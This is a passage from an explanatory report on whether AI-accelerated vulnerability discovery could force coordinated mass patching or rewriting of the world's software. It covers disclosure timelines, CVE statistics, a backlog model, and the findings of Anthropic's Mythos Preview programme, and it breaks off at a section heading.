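# Could AI-driven vulnerability discovery force a coordinated rewrite or mass patching of the world's software?

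## What is a software vulnerability, and how does a fix reach the machines that need it?

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that someone can use to make the program do what its owner forbids, such as handing over private records or running a stranger's commands. Almost all large programs contain some. For decades specialists found them slowly, software makers repaired them mostly one at a time, and the organisations running the software installed the repairs at their own pace. AI systems now find vulnerabilities far faster and more cheaply than people did. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the year's count of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities had passed 100,000 by 13 November 2026, more than double the total for 2025. This raises the question of whether the world may soon have to repair much of its software in one hurried campaign, or even rewrite it.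 The answer depends a good deal on how a repair normally gets from the person who finds a flaw to the machine that has it.

### The basic terms

Suppose two volunteers, called maintainers, look after a small library that makes preview images of pictures. A library is ready-made code that other programs include to do one job. This one is open source, so anyone may read, copy and reuse it. It has a memory-safety flaw, which is an error in how it reads or writes the computer's memory. The older programming languages C and C++ permit errors of this kind, which newer languages such as Rust largely prevent. The library handles ordinary pictures correctly, but a malicious picture could crash the program that opens it or, at worst, let the sender run commands on the machine.

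*The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the handling of such flaws, defines a vulnerability as a condition or behaviour that allows someone to violate an "explicit or implicit security policy". An implicit policy is one that people rely on without writing it down. Everyone who installed the preview library, for example, relied on the unwritten rule that a picture must not be able to run commands on their computer.

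An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability, and a flaw can sit in a program for years without one. An attacker must often combine several flaws to gain control of a target. In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) complain that public debate lumps different things together as "bugs". They distinguish a candidate report (a person or AI model suspects a flaw), an accepted vulnerability (the maintainer agrees that it is a security problem) and an exploitable vulnerability (there is a credible way to attack it). A headline figure of thousands of flaws can therefore mean different things, depending on which of these it counts.

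A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before a fix for it exists, though usage varies. According to Threatpost's *Zero Days Have Staying Power*, researchers at RAND, an American research institute, use the term for any exploitable flaw that has no public fix and is unknown to the vendor (the company that supplies the software).

Security teams also rate the severity of flaws, commonly with a score from 0 to 10 that they sort into low, medium, high and critical. The preview flaw would probably be rated critical, since a stranger could use it to take over a machine remotely. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026), an announcement from Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, points out that severity affects the harm to users but not whether attackers will find the flaw.

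When a flaw becomes public, it normally gets a CVE record, a numbered entry in an international catalogue, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), authorised organisations assign the numbers, and the product's supplier often gets the first chance to do so. Two of these rules affect what the yearly CVE totals mean. Products that share the same flawed code share one number, so the preview flaw counts once even if ten thousand products contain it. Software that was never publicly available should get no number, so the totals leave out the programs that banks, ministries and factories write for themselves.

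### From discovery to installation

CERT/CC divides the handling of a flaw into phases and lists who acts in each. The table uses slightly finer phases for the preview library.

| Stage | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The finder: a researcher or company, perhaps using AI | The finder notices that the library mishandles certain pictures |
| Validation | The finder | The finder shows that the fault is real and has security consequences |
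| Private report | The finder, sometimes through a coordinator such as CERT/CC | The two maintainers receive a confidential description |
| Triage | The maintainers | They confirm the report and decide how urgent it is beside the others waiting |
| Writing the fix | The maintainers, often with the finder's help | They correct the faulty code |
| Testing | The maintainers and the finder | They check that the flaw has gone and that previews still work |
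| Release | The maintainers | They publish a new version and a security notice |
| Packaging | Vendors and projects that redistribute the library | Each puts the new version into its own product and issues an update |
| Installation | Operators: the organisations that run the software | Each tests the update and installs it on its machines |

Triage takes more work than the table shows, because somebody has to read the false alarms too. Pesoli and colleagues calculate the checking effort per genuine flaw by dividing the effort of checking one report by the share of reports that are genuine. If a report takes an hour to check and one in five is genuine, each genuine flaw takes an average of five hours of checking before anyone starts on the repair.

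A patch, or fix, may change only a few lines of code, and those lines can be wrong. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of what AI can do in vulnerability research, cites a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the flaw completely. Project Zero (2019), in an explanation of its policy that it has since updated, recalls several first attempts at fixes that were incomplete or introduced a new vulnerability.

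Releasing a fix may put operators who have not yet installed it in more danger than before, because attackers can compare the new version with the old, see which code changed, and work back to the mistake. With open-source software, they can start even earlier, when the corrected code appears in the project's public files but no installable update exists yet. Project Zero regards a public source-code fix as usually equivalent to disclosure, even if nobody has marked it as a security change. AI models speed up the comparison so much that Silvanovich thinks it reasonable, if imperfect, to assume no delay between patch and exploit, although Lbath and colleagues see no marked shift so far in public records of attacks.

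That exposure can last for months. Lbath and colleagues cite a finding that in large organisations a patch for software on users' computers can take more than six months to reach 90% of the machines. The backlog consists of known flaws that nobody has fixed and flaws whose fixes operators have yet to install.

### Coordinated disclosure and the second finder

The confidential report to the two maintainers followed a practice called coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the software's maker about the flaw privately and allows a set period, commonly 90 days, for a fix to come out before the details become public. Secrecy protects users while the maker works, and the deadline gives the maker a reason to hurry. Before they set deadlines, Project Zero's researchers had spent more than a decade letting makers choose the timetable. Many fixes took over six months, and some reports never led to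 one. Deadlines brought better results. By July 2025, the team had set a 90-day limit on 2,131 flaws and had published only 95 of them without a patch.

Until November 2026, Project Zero also gave users time to install fixes. Under its *90+30 policy*, if a vendor released a fix within 90 days, the team waited another 30 days after the release before publishing the details. If the maintainers of the preview library had released their fix on day 47, the finder would have published on day 77.

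All of this assumes that nobody else, or at least nobody hostile, finds the flaw in the meantime. The 90-day period is widely used, but estimates of how safe that assumption was before AI differ. RAND's 2017 study of a private collection of zero-days found that others had discovered about 5.7% of them after a year, and Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* puts the risk for the first 90 days at under 1%. Lawfare also cautions that the collection was small and perhaps unrepresentative, and that RAND measured how often secret flaws became public, not how often a hostile government quietly finds them. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities and found a much higher rate, with 15% to 20% having at least two independent finders within a year. For Android, Google's phone software, the share reached 20% within 90 days, compared with under 1% in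 RAND's data.

Many people now run similar models over the same code, which ought to make it more common for different people to find the same flaw. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports more rediscovery as models improve but gives no figure. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a case in PHP, a programming language for websites. The security firm Calif found a critical flaw using an OpenAI model, and another firm, Wiz, independently found the same flaw and a second one before either was public. In The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the security researcher Himanshu Anand lists the assumptions behind the 90-day disclosure deadline that he thinks no longer hold, starting with the assumption that only one person has found the flaw.

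Disclosure deadlines are getting shorter. Since 13 November 2026, Project Zero has published details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a fix exists, with narrow exceptions. The period falls to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. For reports made from 1 January 2027, Anthropic will allow 30 days for high-severity and critical flaws and 45 for the rest, with more time where a repair cannot be made faster, as in critical infrastructure. If the preview library's maintainers still needed 47 days, a 30-day rule would make their flaw public 17 days before the fix.

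Whether that trade is a good one depends on how much keeping a flaw secret still protects users. Project Zero used to argue that publishing a handful of unfixed flaws hardly helps attackers, because turning a report into a practical attack takes considerable further work. AI has weakened that argument, but it has also weakened the case for waiting, since attackers may find the flaw themselves. Silvanovich still sees some short-term benefit in delay, which is why the new limits take effect in steps. Some vendors had warned Project Zero that companies facing an impossible deadline might stop trying to meet it.

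### Shared components

The preview library is a concern beyond its two maintainers because other products can include it. CERT/CC's guide explains that many products consist partly of components from other organisations, and that those components often contain others in turn. Suppose one company builds a document viewer that includes the library, a second company builds a patient-records system around the viewer, and a hospital buys that system. The hospital has never heard of the library, and the records company may know only that it uses a viewer. When the maintainers release their fix, the viewer company has to notice it, adopt it and issue an update. The records company then has to do the same with the viewer's update before the hospital has anything to install.

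Willis (2025), also of Project Zero, calls the first part of this delay the "upstream patch gap", when a fix exists at the source but the companies that deliver the code to users have not yet built it into their products. Attackers can read the fix during that time. Because companies build other people's code into their products, a library with two unpaid maintainers can be part of thousands of products whose owners don't know they use it.

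Some shared components are very widely used. McHugh and Burrows (2026) report in *Rush is on to patch AI-discovered software vulnerability* that PHP runs about 70% of the world's websites, and Hendrix and Faler quote an estimate that about 90% of Fortune 500 companies use the Java programming language. When the PHP fixes came out in October 2026, some sites stayed offline for a time. James Sullivan of the Royal United Services Institute, a London research institute, told McHugh and Burrows that different types of software needed different patches, which had to be tested, and that some organisations might still be waiting for theirs.

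### Patching, mass patching and rewriting

In normal times, the preview library is patched continuously. Maintainers fix flaws as they turn up, and operators install the updates in the next maintenance period. When a single flaw is urgent, everyone who uses the affected component has to go through the same routine in days, even if the component is as common as PHP.

Mass patching would mean fixing and updating a large share of the world's software within one urgent period. Operators would face the preview library's update at the same time as updates to their databases, phones, routers and factory controllers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects something similar. In *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’*, it tells all organisations to get ready for a wave of patches that will address decades of "technical debt", the backlog of technical problems that builds up when organisations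 put short-term gains ahead of resilience.

A rewrite replaces existing code with new code, usually in a language or design that rules out whole classes of flaw. Rewriting the preview library in Rust would remove most of its memory-safety flaws, including ones nobody has found, but it would not prevent a mistake about who may see which picture. The later stages in the table would still apply, because the viewer company, the records company and the hospital would each have to adopt the new library just as they adopt a patch.

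Any of these could happen with or without coordination. In coordinated disclosure, coordination means that a few parties agree about one flaw. The PHP response went further. According to OpenAI, maintainers, researchers and security companies worked together for two months and prepared protections before the announcement. A worldwide campaign would also need common priorities, to decide, for example, whether the preview library comes before the router, and a common timetable, so that companies that depend on each other's updates do not all wait for one another. It would need a body with the authority to require the work or the money to pay for it. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026), on the blog Schneier on Security, relays a call for a national and international effort of this kind among governments, vendors, infrastructure operators and emergency response organisations. Secrecy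 would be one difficulty, since CERT/CC's experience suggests that a leak becomes more likely the more parties share a secret and the longer they keep it.

"Forced" is vaguer, because it doesn't specify what does the forcing. Ollie Whitehouse of the NCSC, quoted in Computer Weekly, expects a "forced correction" of technical debt across all types of software. A law could require fixes by a certain date. Insurers could refuse to cover companies running unpatched systems, and large customers could refuse to buy from them. Or attacks could do so much damage that operators see no alternative to patching. But attacks hit operators at different times, so they could force a huge amount of uncoordinated patching, while a law or a very large buyer can set one date for everybody.

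## Why might AI make much of the world's software unsafe at the same time?

Attacks could force a worldwide repair only if a great deal of software became dangerous to run in the same period. Several writers argued in 2026 that AI will bring this about. Their reasoning, put together, has five premises:

1. Widely used code contains many flaws that nobody has found yet.
2. AI makes finding them cheap.
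3. Nobody can keep that ability from attackers for long.
4. People can find and use flaws faster than others can write and install the fixes.
5. Organisations share components, so one flaw exposes many of them together.

The first conclusion is that much of the world's software becomes unsafe during the same period. The second is that only mass patching or a rewrite can make it safe again.

Software can become unsafe without changing. A program may have been fairly safe in 2025 because a specialist needed months to search it for flaws, but it becomes unsafe once a criminal can search it with little effort. The danger arises because attackers get the new AI tools too and fixes come late. If only software makers had the tools, software would become safer. Much of the world's software becomes unsafe at about the same time because a new AI model can search all kinds of code as soon as people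 get access to it, and because many products share components.

### Who argues for the premises

In *Y2K 2.0*, the technology commentator Anil Dash (2026) compares the situation to the year 2000 problem, when organisations everywhere had to update software that stored years as two digits. Dash writes that this time nobody knows which systems have the fault or when the deadline falls. Dash advises everyone to assume that every substantial body of code now in use is exploitable. This is a strong version of premise 1, which Dash offers as a rule for planning, without measurements to support it.

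Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cybersecurity official, blames the abundance of flaws on technical debt in an abstract reproduced on Schneier on Security, as does the NCSC in its patch wave warning. The NCSC says AI can exploit this debt at scale when used by "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals". But in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier expects AI to give unsophisticated attackers abilities far beyond their own understanding. If Schneier is right, far more people could do serious damage.

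There is less dispute about the cost of discovery. At a forum on 30 July, Deana O'Meara of the chipmaker NVIDIA described how falling costs have moved the difficulty from finding flaws to checking, coordinating and fixing them (CVE Program, 2026). Ken Williams of Broadcom, another technology company, pointed out that the best models still require money and infrastructure that many organisations lack. Schneier is uncertain whether AI will search commercial software as well as it searches open-source software, since attackers usually don't have the source code, but expected in April that it soon would. Schneier is also uncertain how the cost will change once only subtle flaws remain.

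Premise 3 concerns access. In April 2026, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding flaws, and at first restricted it to selected partners. Dash calls it luck that a relatively careful company was ahead and expects its competitors to be more reckless. Schneier argues that as people run powerful models on their own computers, AI companies' efforts to detect and stop misuse will matter less and less. Open-weight models create this problem because anyone can download them and their makers cannot withdraw access. In a later essay, *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026), Schneier notes that Mythos isn't unique and that later models will surpass it. Restricting a model therefore delays attackers, and the value of the delay depends on how much repair gets done before they catch up. Hathaway wants governments and companies to use that time to speed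 up repair.

Premise 4 concerns whether defenders can repair flaws fast enough, and Schneier is unsure. In May Schneier wrote that finding and exploiting a flaw seems easier than finding and fixing one. A fix requires more testing and a broader understanding of the program, and large organisations test updates before installing them because a bad one could break their systems. But Schneier thinks defenders will gain the advantage if AI learns to write patches reliably and test them on a copy of the customer's system. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, was more pessimistic in November. According to a news report cited by Hendrix and Faler, Clinton predicted a "vulnerability tsunami" within months and too little time to patch critical infrastructure.

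Dash traces premise 5 to the tens of millions of programmers who begin a project by collecting other people's code, assuming somebody else has checked it. One such component, the data-transfer tool curl, has "many billion installations", according to its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*. Schneier explains that attackers can find a flaw once and use it against many targets, while fixing it may require cooperation among all the companies that supply the affected products. But sharing code also helps defenders, because one discovery and one repair can serve everyone who uses the component.

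Even writers who accept all five premises expect some software to be safer than the rest. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, expect defenders to win eventually, especially where patches are easy to install and check, as on phones, web browsers and the big internet services. They worry more about cars, fridges, electrical transformers and old banking and airline systems. Because many of those will get fixes late, Schneier and Raghavan think there may be "a few years of constant hacks" before defenders win.

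### Those who reject the alarm

By mid-November 2026, Hendrix and Faler had collected 25 names for the flood of flaws, including "vulnpocalypse", "bugmageddon" and "patchpocalypse". Some specialists object to these names. Lindsey Cerkovnik, then a branch chief at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), recalled a presenter at a CVE Program session who wanted to "kill the word 'vulnpocalypse'" because it was inaccurate. Cerkovnik had some sympathy with this view, saying that people find it harder to act on a serious threat if it has an unserious name and sounds unsolvable (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026).

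In a talk at the July forum called "The Vulnpocalypse is Cancelled", Jerry Gamblin of the security company Empirical Security argued that the CVE catalogue grows partly because more organisations now report what they find. Only a small fraction of its entries ever require urgent action. Robert Hansen of the firm Rude Evidence told the same forum that disclosures were growing much faster than the number of flaws attackers use. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) gives a figure for that gap from research by the company VulnCheck. However, an attacker who finds a flaw with AI has no reason to announce it, so a figure like this may miss some.

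Even if these objections are right that many flaws need not mean great danger, the flaws still create a heavy workload. Participants who answered the forum's survey said that their work on vulnerabilities had increased sharply and that they could hardly sustain the current pace.

In *can we stop with the vulnerability fear, uncertainty and doubt, please* (2026), Shubham Shah, whose team at Searchlight Cyber uses AI to look for flaws, objects to the publicity that flaws receive. Shah would treat a flaw as an emergency only if it is easy to exploit and likely to lead to mass compromise. Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in a widely used logging component, meets that standard. Shah thinks the PHP and Java flaws of autumn 2026 do not, although operators should still patch them. If every discovery makes the news, Shah fears that tired defenders will respond slowly to one that threatens the whole internet.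 But Shah's account also partly supports the people Shah criticises. The team had identified the Java flaw by 22 September but did not report it, because it affected a limited set of chips and was awkward to exploit. So at least two groups had found the same flaw, and the company that had to fix it could have heard sooner.

Ellis (2026), in *Dichotomies*, takes a position between the two camps. Casey Ellis founded Bugcrowd, a company that organises outside hackers to look for flaws in its customers' systems. Ellis agrees that a huge number of flaws remain unfixed but says that this was true before AI. A real "vulnpocalypse" would require exploitation on an industrial scale, which Ellis had not seen by late October but regards as "somewhat inevitable". Ellis also points out that finding a flaw and exploiting it take different skills. This matters for premise 4, because even if AI made discovery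 a hundred times faster, some flaws could still take attackers months to exploit, while others could take almost no work.

### Flaws as a queue

Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, mathematically models the race between finding flaws and fixing them. Each system contains hidden flaws, and developers introduce more when they release code, add components or change settings. People find a share of the hidden flaws in each period, and AI multiplies that share. Genuine findings join a backlog, and the organisation can fix only a limited number of them per period. The organisation also removes some hidden flaws before anyone finds them by simplifying or retiring software.

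In a simplified version, every finding is genuine and nobody retires anything. Two sums then describe each month:

- hidden flaws at the end = hidden flaws at the start + new flaws − flaws found
- backlog at the end = backlog at the start + flaws found − flaws fixed

In an invented example, a large organisation has 1,000 hidden software flaws, gains 15 new ones each month, and can fix 20 a month. If people find 1% of the hidden flaws each month, they find 10 in the first month, and the staff fix them all. The number of hidden flaws slowly grows towards 1,500, at which point people would find 15 a month, matching the 15 new ones. The staff can still fix that many, so no backlog forms.

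Now suppose AI raises the discovery rate to 10%. In the first month 100 flaws arrive, the staff fix 20, and 80 have to wait. As the pool empties, arrivals fall to 15 + 85 × 0.9ⁿ a month after *n* months, which stays above 20 for the first 27 months. The backlog then peaks at about 666. Because 15 new flaws still enter each month, the staff can reduce it by at most five a month, so it clears around month 170, more than 14 years after the start.

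| Found each month | New flaws a month | Fixes a month | Arrivals in the first month | Largest backlog | Backlog clears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15 | 20 | 10 | None | Never forms |
| 10% | 15 | 20 | 100 | About 666, after 27 months | After about 170 months |
| 10% | 15 | 40 | 100 | About 310, after 12 months | After about 33 months |
| 10% | 25 | 20 | 100 | Keeps growing | Never |

Doubling the capacity from 20 fixes a month to 40 cuts the time by four-fifths. New flaws take up 15 fixes a month either way, so the number left for old flaws rises from five to 25.

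The example also shows why premise 3 matters so much. After 27 months, the organisation has about 865 unfixed flaws, hidden and known together, at the 10% rate, compared with about 1,120 at the 1% rate. Faster discovery leaves it with fewer flaws because its staff have enough findings to keep them fully occupied. If nobody else could find the flaws, its software would be safer than before. It is in more danger only if attackers search with similar tools and find some of the 666 waiting flaws before the staff fix them.

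Faghani adds two effects that make a backlog worse than its size suggests. When more findings arrive than people can sort, dangerous flaws may wait behind trivial ones. And if AI helps attackers build exploits faster, each flaw is open to attack for longer. If a repair takes 60 days and an exploit takes 40, attackers have 20 days to use the exploit. If AI cuts the time to build the exploit to four days, they have 56.

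Faghani also simulated 260 connected systems with flaws discovered up to ten times faster than normal. Backlogs and compromises rose as discovery sped up. These simulations use synthetic settings and are not calibrated to real organisations, so they illustrate how the model behaves but do not predict how many systems attackers would break into. Faghani suggests that organisations could estimate their repair rate from records of completed work, and the rate of new flaws from release histories.

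### A temporary surge or a permanent overload

The table shows two different problems. One is a temporary surge, which the organisation faces with 15 new flaws a month and capacity for 20 fixes. AI reveals many old flaws in a short time, and then the surge ends. Extra capacity therefore helps a great deal, even if it is temporary. If the organisation doubles its capacity for 33 months, it clears the backlog, and by then fewer than 18 flaws arrive each month, so the original staff can cope again. Hendrix and Faler report that Bank of America bought extra capacity of this kind when it brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found.

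If 25 new flaws enter an organisation's software each month and its staff can fix only 20, removing every existing flaw, hidden and known, would relieve the overload only temporarily. Once new flaws were being found as fast as they entered, the backlog would grow by five a month, or 60 a year. To prevent this, the organisation would have to raise its repair capacity permanently or reduce the inflow, for example by writing safer code or running less software.

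A rewrite could reduce the number of new flaws being introduced, but only if the new code contains fewer flaws and developers continue to write it that way. Schneier judged in April that programs written by AI on demand were generally full of vulnerabilities, though he expected them to improve, and Hathaway counts AI-assisted coding among the growing risks. AI could therefore help remove old flaws while adding new ones. Better models might also find kinds of flaw that earlier models missed, which would produce repeated surges of discoveries with little time to recover between them.

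Observers disagree about whether the 2026 flood of reports will last. Lisa Olson of Microsoft said in August that it was the new normal, "for now anyway". In November The Register reported that Linus Torvalds, the creator of the Linux operating system, saw signs that the flood of patches had peaked. A one-off campaign to patch or rewrite software makes sense if Torvalds's observation holds for software in general. If the volume Olson described lasts, the campaign would have to be followed by permanently faster repair or safer code.

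### Are patching and rewriting the only remedies?

Even if much of the world's software is unsafe, it doesn't follow that only mass patching or a rewrite will help. To do harm, an attacker has to reach a flaw and then get from there to something valuable. Repair removes the flaw, but an organisation can also make the flaw harder to reach, or make it harder for an attacker who exploits it to get to anything valuable.

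The hospital whose records system contains the faulty picture-preview library could make an attack less likely or less damaging without fixing the library. It could isolate the viewer so that an attacker who took it over could not reach the patient records, add defences such as a filter that blocks malicious pictures before the library opens them, or disconnect the system from the internet. If only trusted staff can load pictures, it could instead decide to accept the risk.

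Several writers who raise the alarm recommend such measures. Dash doubts that installing updates will protect everyone and asks, "Does that device need to be online?" Schneier imagines AI that continuously inspects incoming data and stops attacks before they reach old software that nobody can reliably patch. According to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*, Ollie Whitehouse of the NCSC said patching alone would not solve every problem and urged software makers to adopt memory safety and containment. Cerkovnik wants security managers to be ready to persuade their superiors that never patching something "is an option".

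Faghani's model also gives some support for isolating systems. Whether an attack spreads through a network depends on the links between systems as well as the backlog in each, so a large backlog can remain a local problem if the links are weak enough. However, the reported results do not support Faghani's conclusion that weakening the links can limit the spread better than faster repair alone in networks with a few heavily connected hubs. Doubling repair capacity lowered the risk score to 0.657, while cutting the strength of the links by 60% left it at 0.828. Doing both lowered it to 0.623, only slightly better than faster repair alone.

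These alternatives have drawbacks. A disconnected records system may be useless to a doctor in another building. Accepting a risk requires someone to judge it correctly, and Chris Nims of the bank Capital One told the July forum that engineers can spend longer deciding whether a flaw is exploitable than it would take to fix it. Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys warned that minor weaknesses can become serious in combination. An organisation that accepts 50 small risks separately may therefore be accepting a large one unknowingly.

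Even complete repair would not restore safety by itself. Ellis lists other weaknesses that attackers use, such as wrong settings, excessive trust between systems, and exposed passwords or data. Ellis considers these easier to attack than memory errors, more widespread, and harder to fix at scale.

The second conclusion therefore requires a sixth premise, that for most important systems the alternatives protect too little or cost too much. This may well be true of a public website, which has to accept data from strangers and which its owner can usually update. It is harder to defend for the cars, transformers and old industrial equipment that worry Schneier and Raghavan most. Much of that equipment has no security team to produce a patch or no way to install one, so its owners must replace it, isolate it or live with the risk.

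## What has AI found so far, and is the supply of flaws running out?

By late 2026 there was strong evidence that AI makes flaws cheap to find and that nobody can keep that ability from attackers for long. It is harder to tell whether widely used code still contains many flaws, because nobody can count the remaining ones. People can only count the flaws each new search method finds and see whether that number eventually falls.

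### What AI systems can do unaided

The November 2026 survey by Lbath and colleagues, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and universities in Grenoble and Maryland, rates AI systems from level 0 to 5 on a scale modelled on the one for self-driving cars. At level 1 the AI only advises a person, and at level 2 it carries out steps a person specifies. At level 3 it plans and runs the whole task, but a person has to prepare each target or help when it gets stuck. A level 4 system completes the task on a given target without help, and a level 5 system also chooses its own targets.

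Lbath and colleagues score correctness separately, as the share of a system's results that the maintainer, the vendor or an independent reviewer accepts as correct. A level counts only if most of the results are correct, and about nine in ten normally counts as expert. This score doesn't measure how many flaws a system misses. A system that reported ten genuine flaws in a program containing a thousand would rate as expert even if the other 990 remained undiscovered.

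The table gives the month in which somebody first showed each ability on real software.

| Ability, without human help | Any system | A system anyone can sign up for | An open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds flaws, most reports correct | June 2025 | November 2025 | April 2026 |
| Finds flaws as accurately as an expert | August 2025 | May 2026 | October 2026 |
| Does so in code that experts had examined for years | May 2026 | Not yet | Not yet |
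| Writes fixes, most of them correct | October 2025 | October 2025 | Not yet |
| Writes fixes as accurately as an expert | September 2026 | Not yet | Not yet |

In 2024, AI mostly did single steps inside processes that people had designed. It was arguably finding real flaws unaided by June 2025, a date based on the company XBOW, whose AI agent reported flaws through HackerOne, a platform where companies invite outsiders to test their software. The companies judged 72% of 886 reports to be genuine. XBOW's staff had reviewed the reports before sending them, so a stricter reader might prefer August 2025, when another system reached 97% on Android apps. Both dates are well before Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April 2026.

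Lbath and colleagues used AI agents to do most of the reading for the survey, from a collection of more than 50,000 sources, and two of the researchers checked the results. At first the researchers agreed with the agents' autonomy ratings in only 10 of 16 cases. After they wrote stricter rules and had the agents score everything again, they agreed in 15 of 16. Many of the sources come from companies describing their own products, but when the researchers kept only results with checkable details or independent confirmation, the main dates for discovery moved by just two months.

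The last column of the table shows that open-weight models, which attackers can also use, matched the first systems at finding flaws after 10 to 14 months. The real delay was probably shorter, because the dates depend on when somebody documented a use. The Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM 5.3 in August 2026, four months after Mythos Preview reached its first users. In an Anthropic test on flaws in web browser engines, GLM 5.3 built complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. Lbath and colleagues estimated the usual delay at about eight months across twelve security benchmarks, while Britain's AI Security Institute and the research group Epoch AI estimated it at four to seven. Restricting the best models therefore gives defenders months to make repairs, but a worldwide campaign might need years.

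### Who got Mythos Preview, and what it found

Anthropic released Mythos Preview through a programme for defenders. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners: the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services; the chip and network equipment makers NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom; the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use.

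Independent researchers could use only public models. Chinese and Russian companies could not join either, because Anthropic's terms already barred them from all its models (Mosk, 2026, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*). On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It also predicted that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. GLM 5.3, which came close to Anthropic's model on at least one important test, appeared two months later. In October, Anthropic replaced the partner list with three levels of access that security professionals can apply for.

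Some of the first flaws AI found were very old. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw that let a stranger crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the flaw.

Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the partners found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws in about a month. Anthropic itself used the model to search over 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 suspected flaws, 6,202 of which the model rated high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, examined 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real flaws, but that only 1,094 were high or critical.

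Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, thinks the results fall short of the publicity. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Anthropic's list had grown to 37,966 findings by 2 November, but Garrity could trace only 442 CVE records to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total. That comparison is a little unfair to Glasswing because Anthropic had made only 7,349 of the findings public, and flaws that Microsoft or Google find in their own products with Mythos don't normally carry Anthropic's name.

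Garrity's objection to the accuracy figures is stronger. Anthropic now sends some findings that no person has checked to maintainers who ask for them. The maintainers of curl, the data-transfer tool, decided that 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities and rated six as low severity, with nine still to assess. By contrast, 97% of reports proved valid at wolfSSL, an encryption library, according to Lbath and colleagues. Maintainers therefore can't predict much from a single accuracy rate for a model, because accuracy depends on the code, on what the project counts as a security problem, and on whether anyone has filtered the reports.

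### The surge in public records

Lbath and colleagues also analysed the CVE catalogue, with these results:

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CVE records, January to October | 39,638 | 89,749 |
| Share rated critical or high | 46% | 56% (July to October) |
| Records that name an AI system as finder | 268 (whole year) | 2,290 (to October) |
| Different people and teams credited, January to October | 3,987 | 10,326 |
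| Share of credits that went to first-time finders | 51% | 70% |

Organisations published 4,302 records in January 2026 and 16,949 in October, a steep rise that the annual figures don't show. If 56% of October's records were critical or high severity, that month had about 9,500 severe flaws, compared with about 1,800 in an average month of 2025.

The share of severe flaws still rose, to 57%, when Lbath and colleagues held the mix of organisations publishing records at its 2025 proportions, so a change in that mix does not fully explain the rise. The share had already grown from 38% in 2023 to 42% in 2024. Flaws in records that name an AI finder were about as severe as those in other records from the same organisations, so there is no sign that AI is especially likely to find dangerous flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, sees mostly low- and medium-severity flaws.

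From July to October 2026, people also reported severe flaws at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025. This figure covers only records that researchers can date from the software's history, which include most of those for Linux but only 2 to 3% of the others. Most of the increase came from a general surge in reports that included newer flaws too, since old flaws' share of dated records rose by only 6 to 9 percentage points.

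### How much of the surge comes from AI?

Only 2.4 to 2.8% of the records in each quarter of 2026 list an AI system as the finder. The number of such records rose by about 2,000, while the total rose by about 50,000, so openly credited AI finds explain only about 4% of the increase. The true share must be larger, though nobody knows by how much, because 57% of the year's records list no finder and a person who used AI may take the credit.

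Better record-keeping would help. According to The Next Web's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked*, the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, now ask contributors to label patches they wrote with AI's help. The labels should be easy to count, but nobody had published a total.

Some of the growth may have little to do with discovery. As Jerry Gamblin points out, more organisations now report what they find. A company that starts assigning CVE numbers to flaws it used to fix quietly will add records even if it finds nothing new. Two thirds of the increase came from six organisations that issue CVE numbers: GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel project, Chrome and Microsoft. A change of practice at a few of these could change the world total a good deal.

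Still, a change in paperwork would not easily explain the whole pattern. The rise covers every class of flaw and about two thirds of the largest issuers. Records that vendors and projects issued for their own software grew by a factor of 2.8, compared with at most 1.3 in any year from 2019 to 2025. Records from outside issuers grew by a factor of only 1.6. Vendors could always read their own code, and Lbath and colleagues infer that they have gained the most from AI so far. The large number of first-time finders is also consistent with AI contributing to the rise, since AI lets people look for flaws without years of training.

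### What access to Mythos changed

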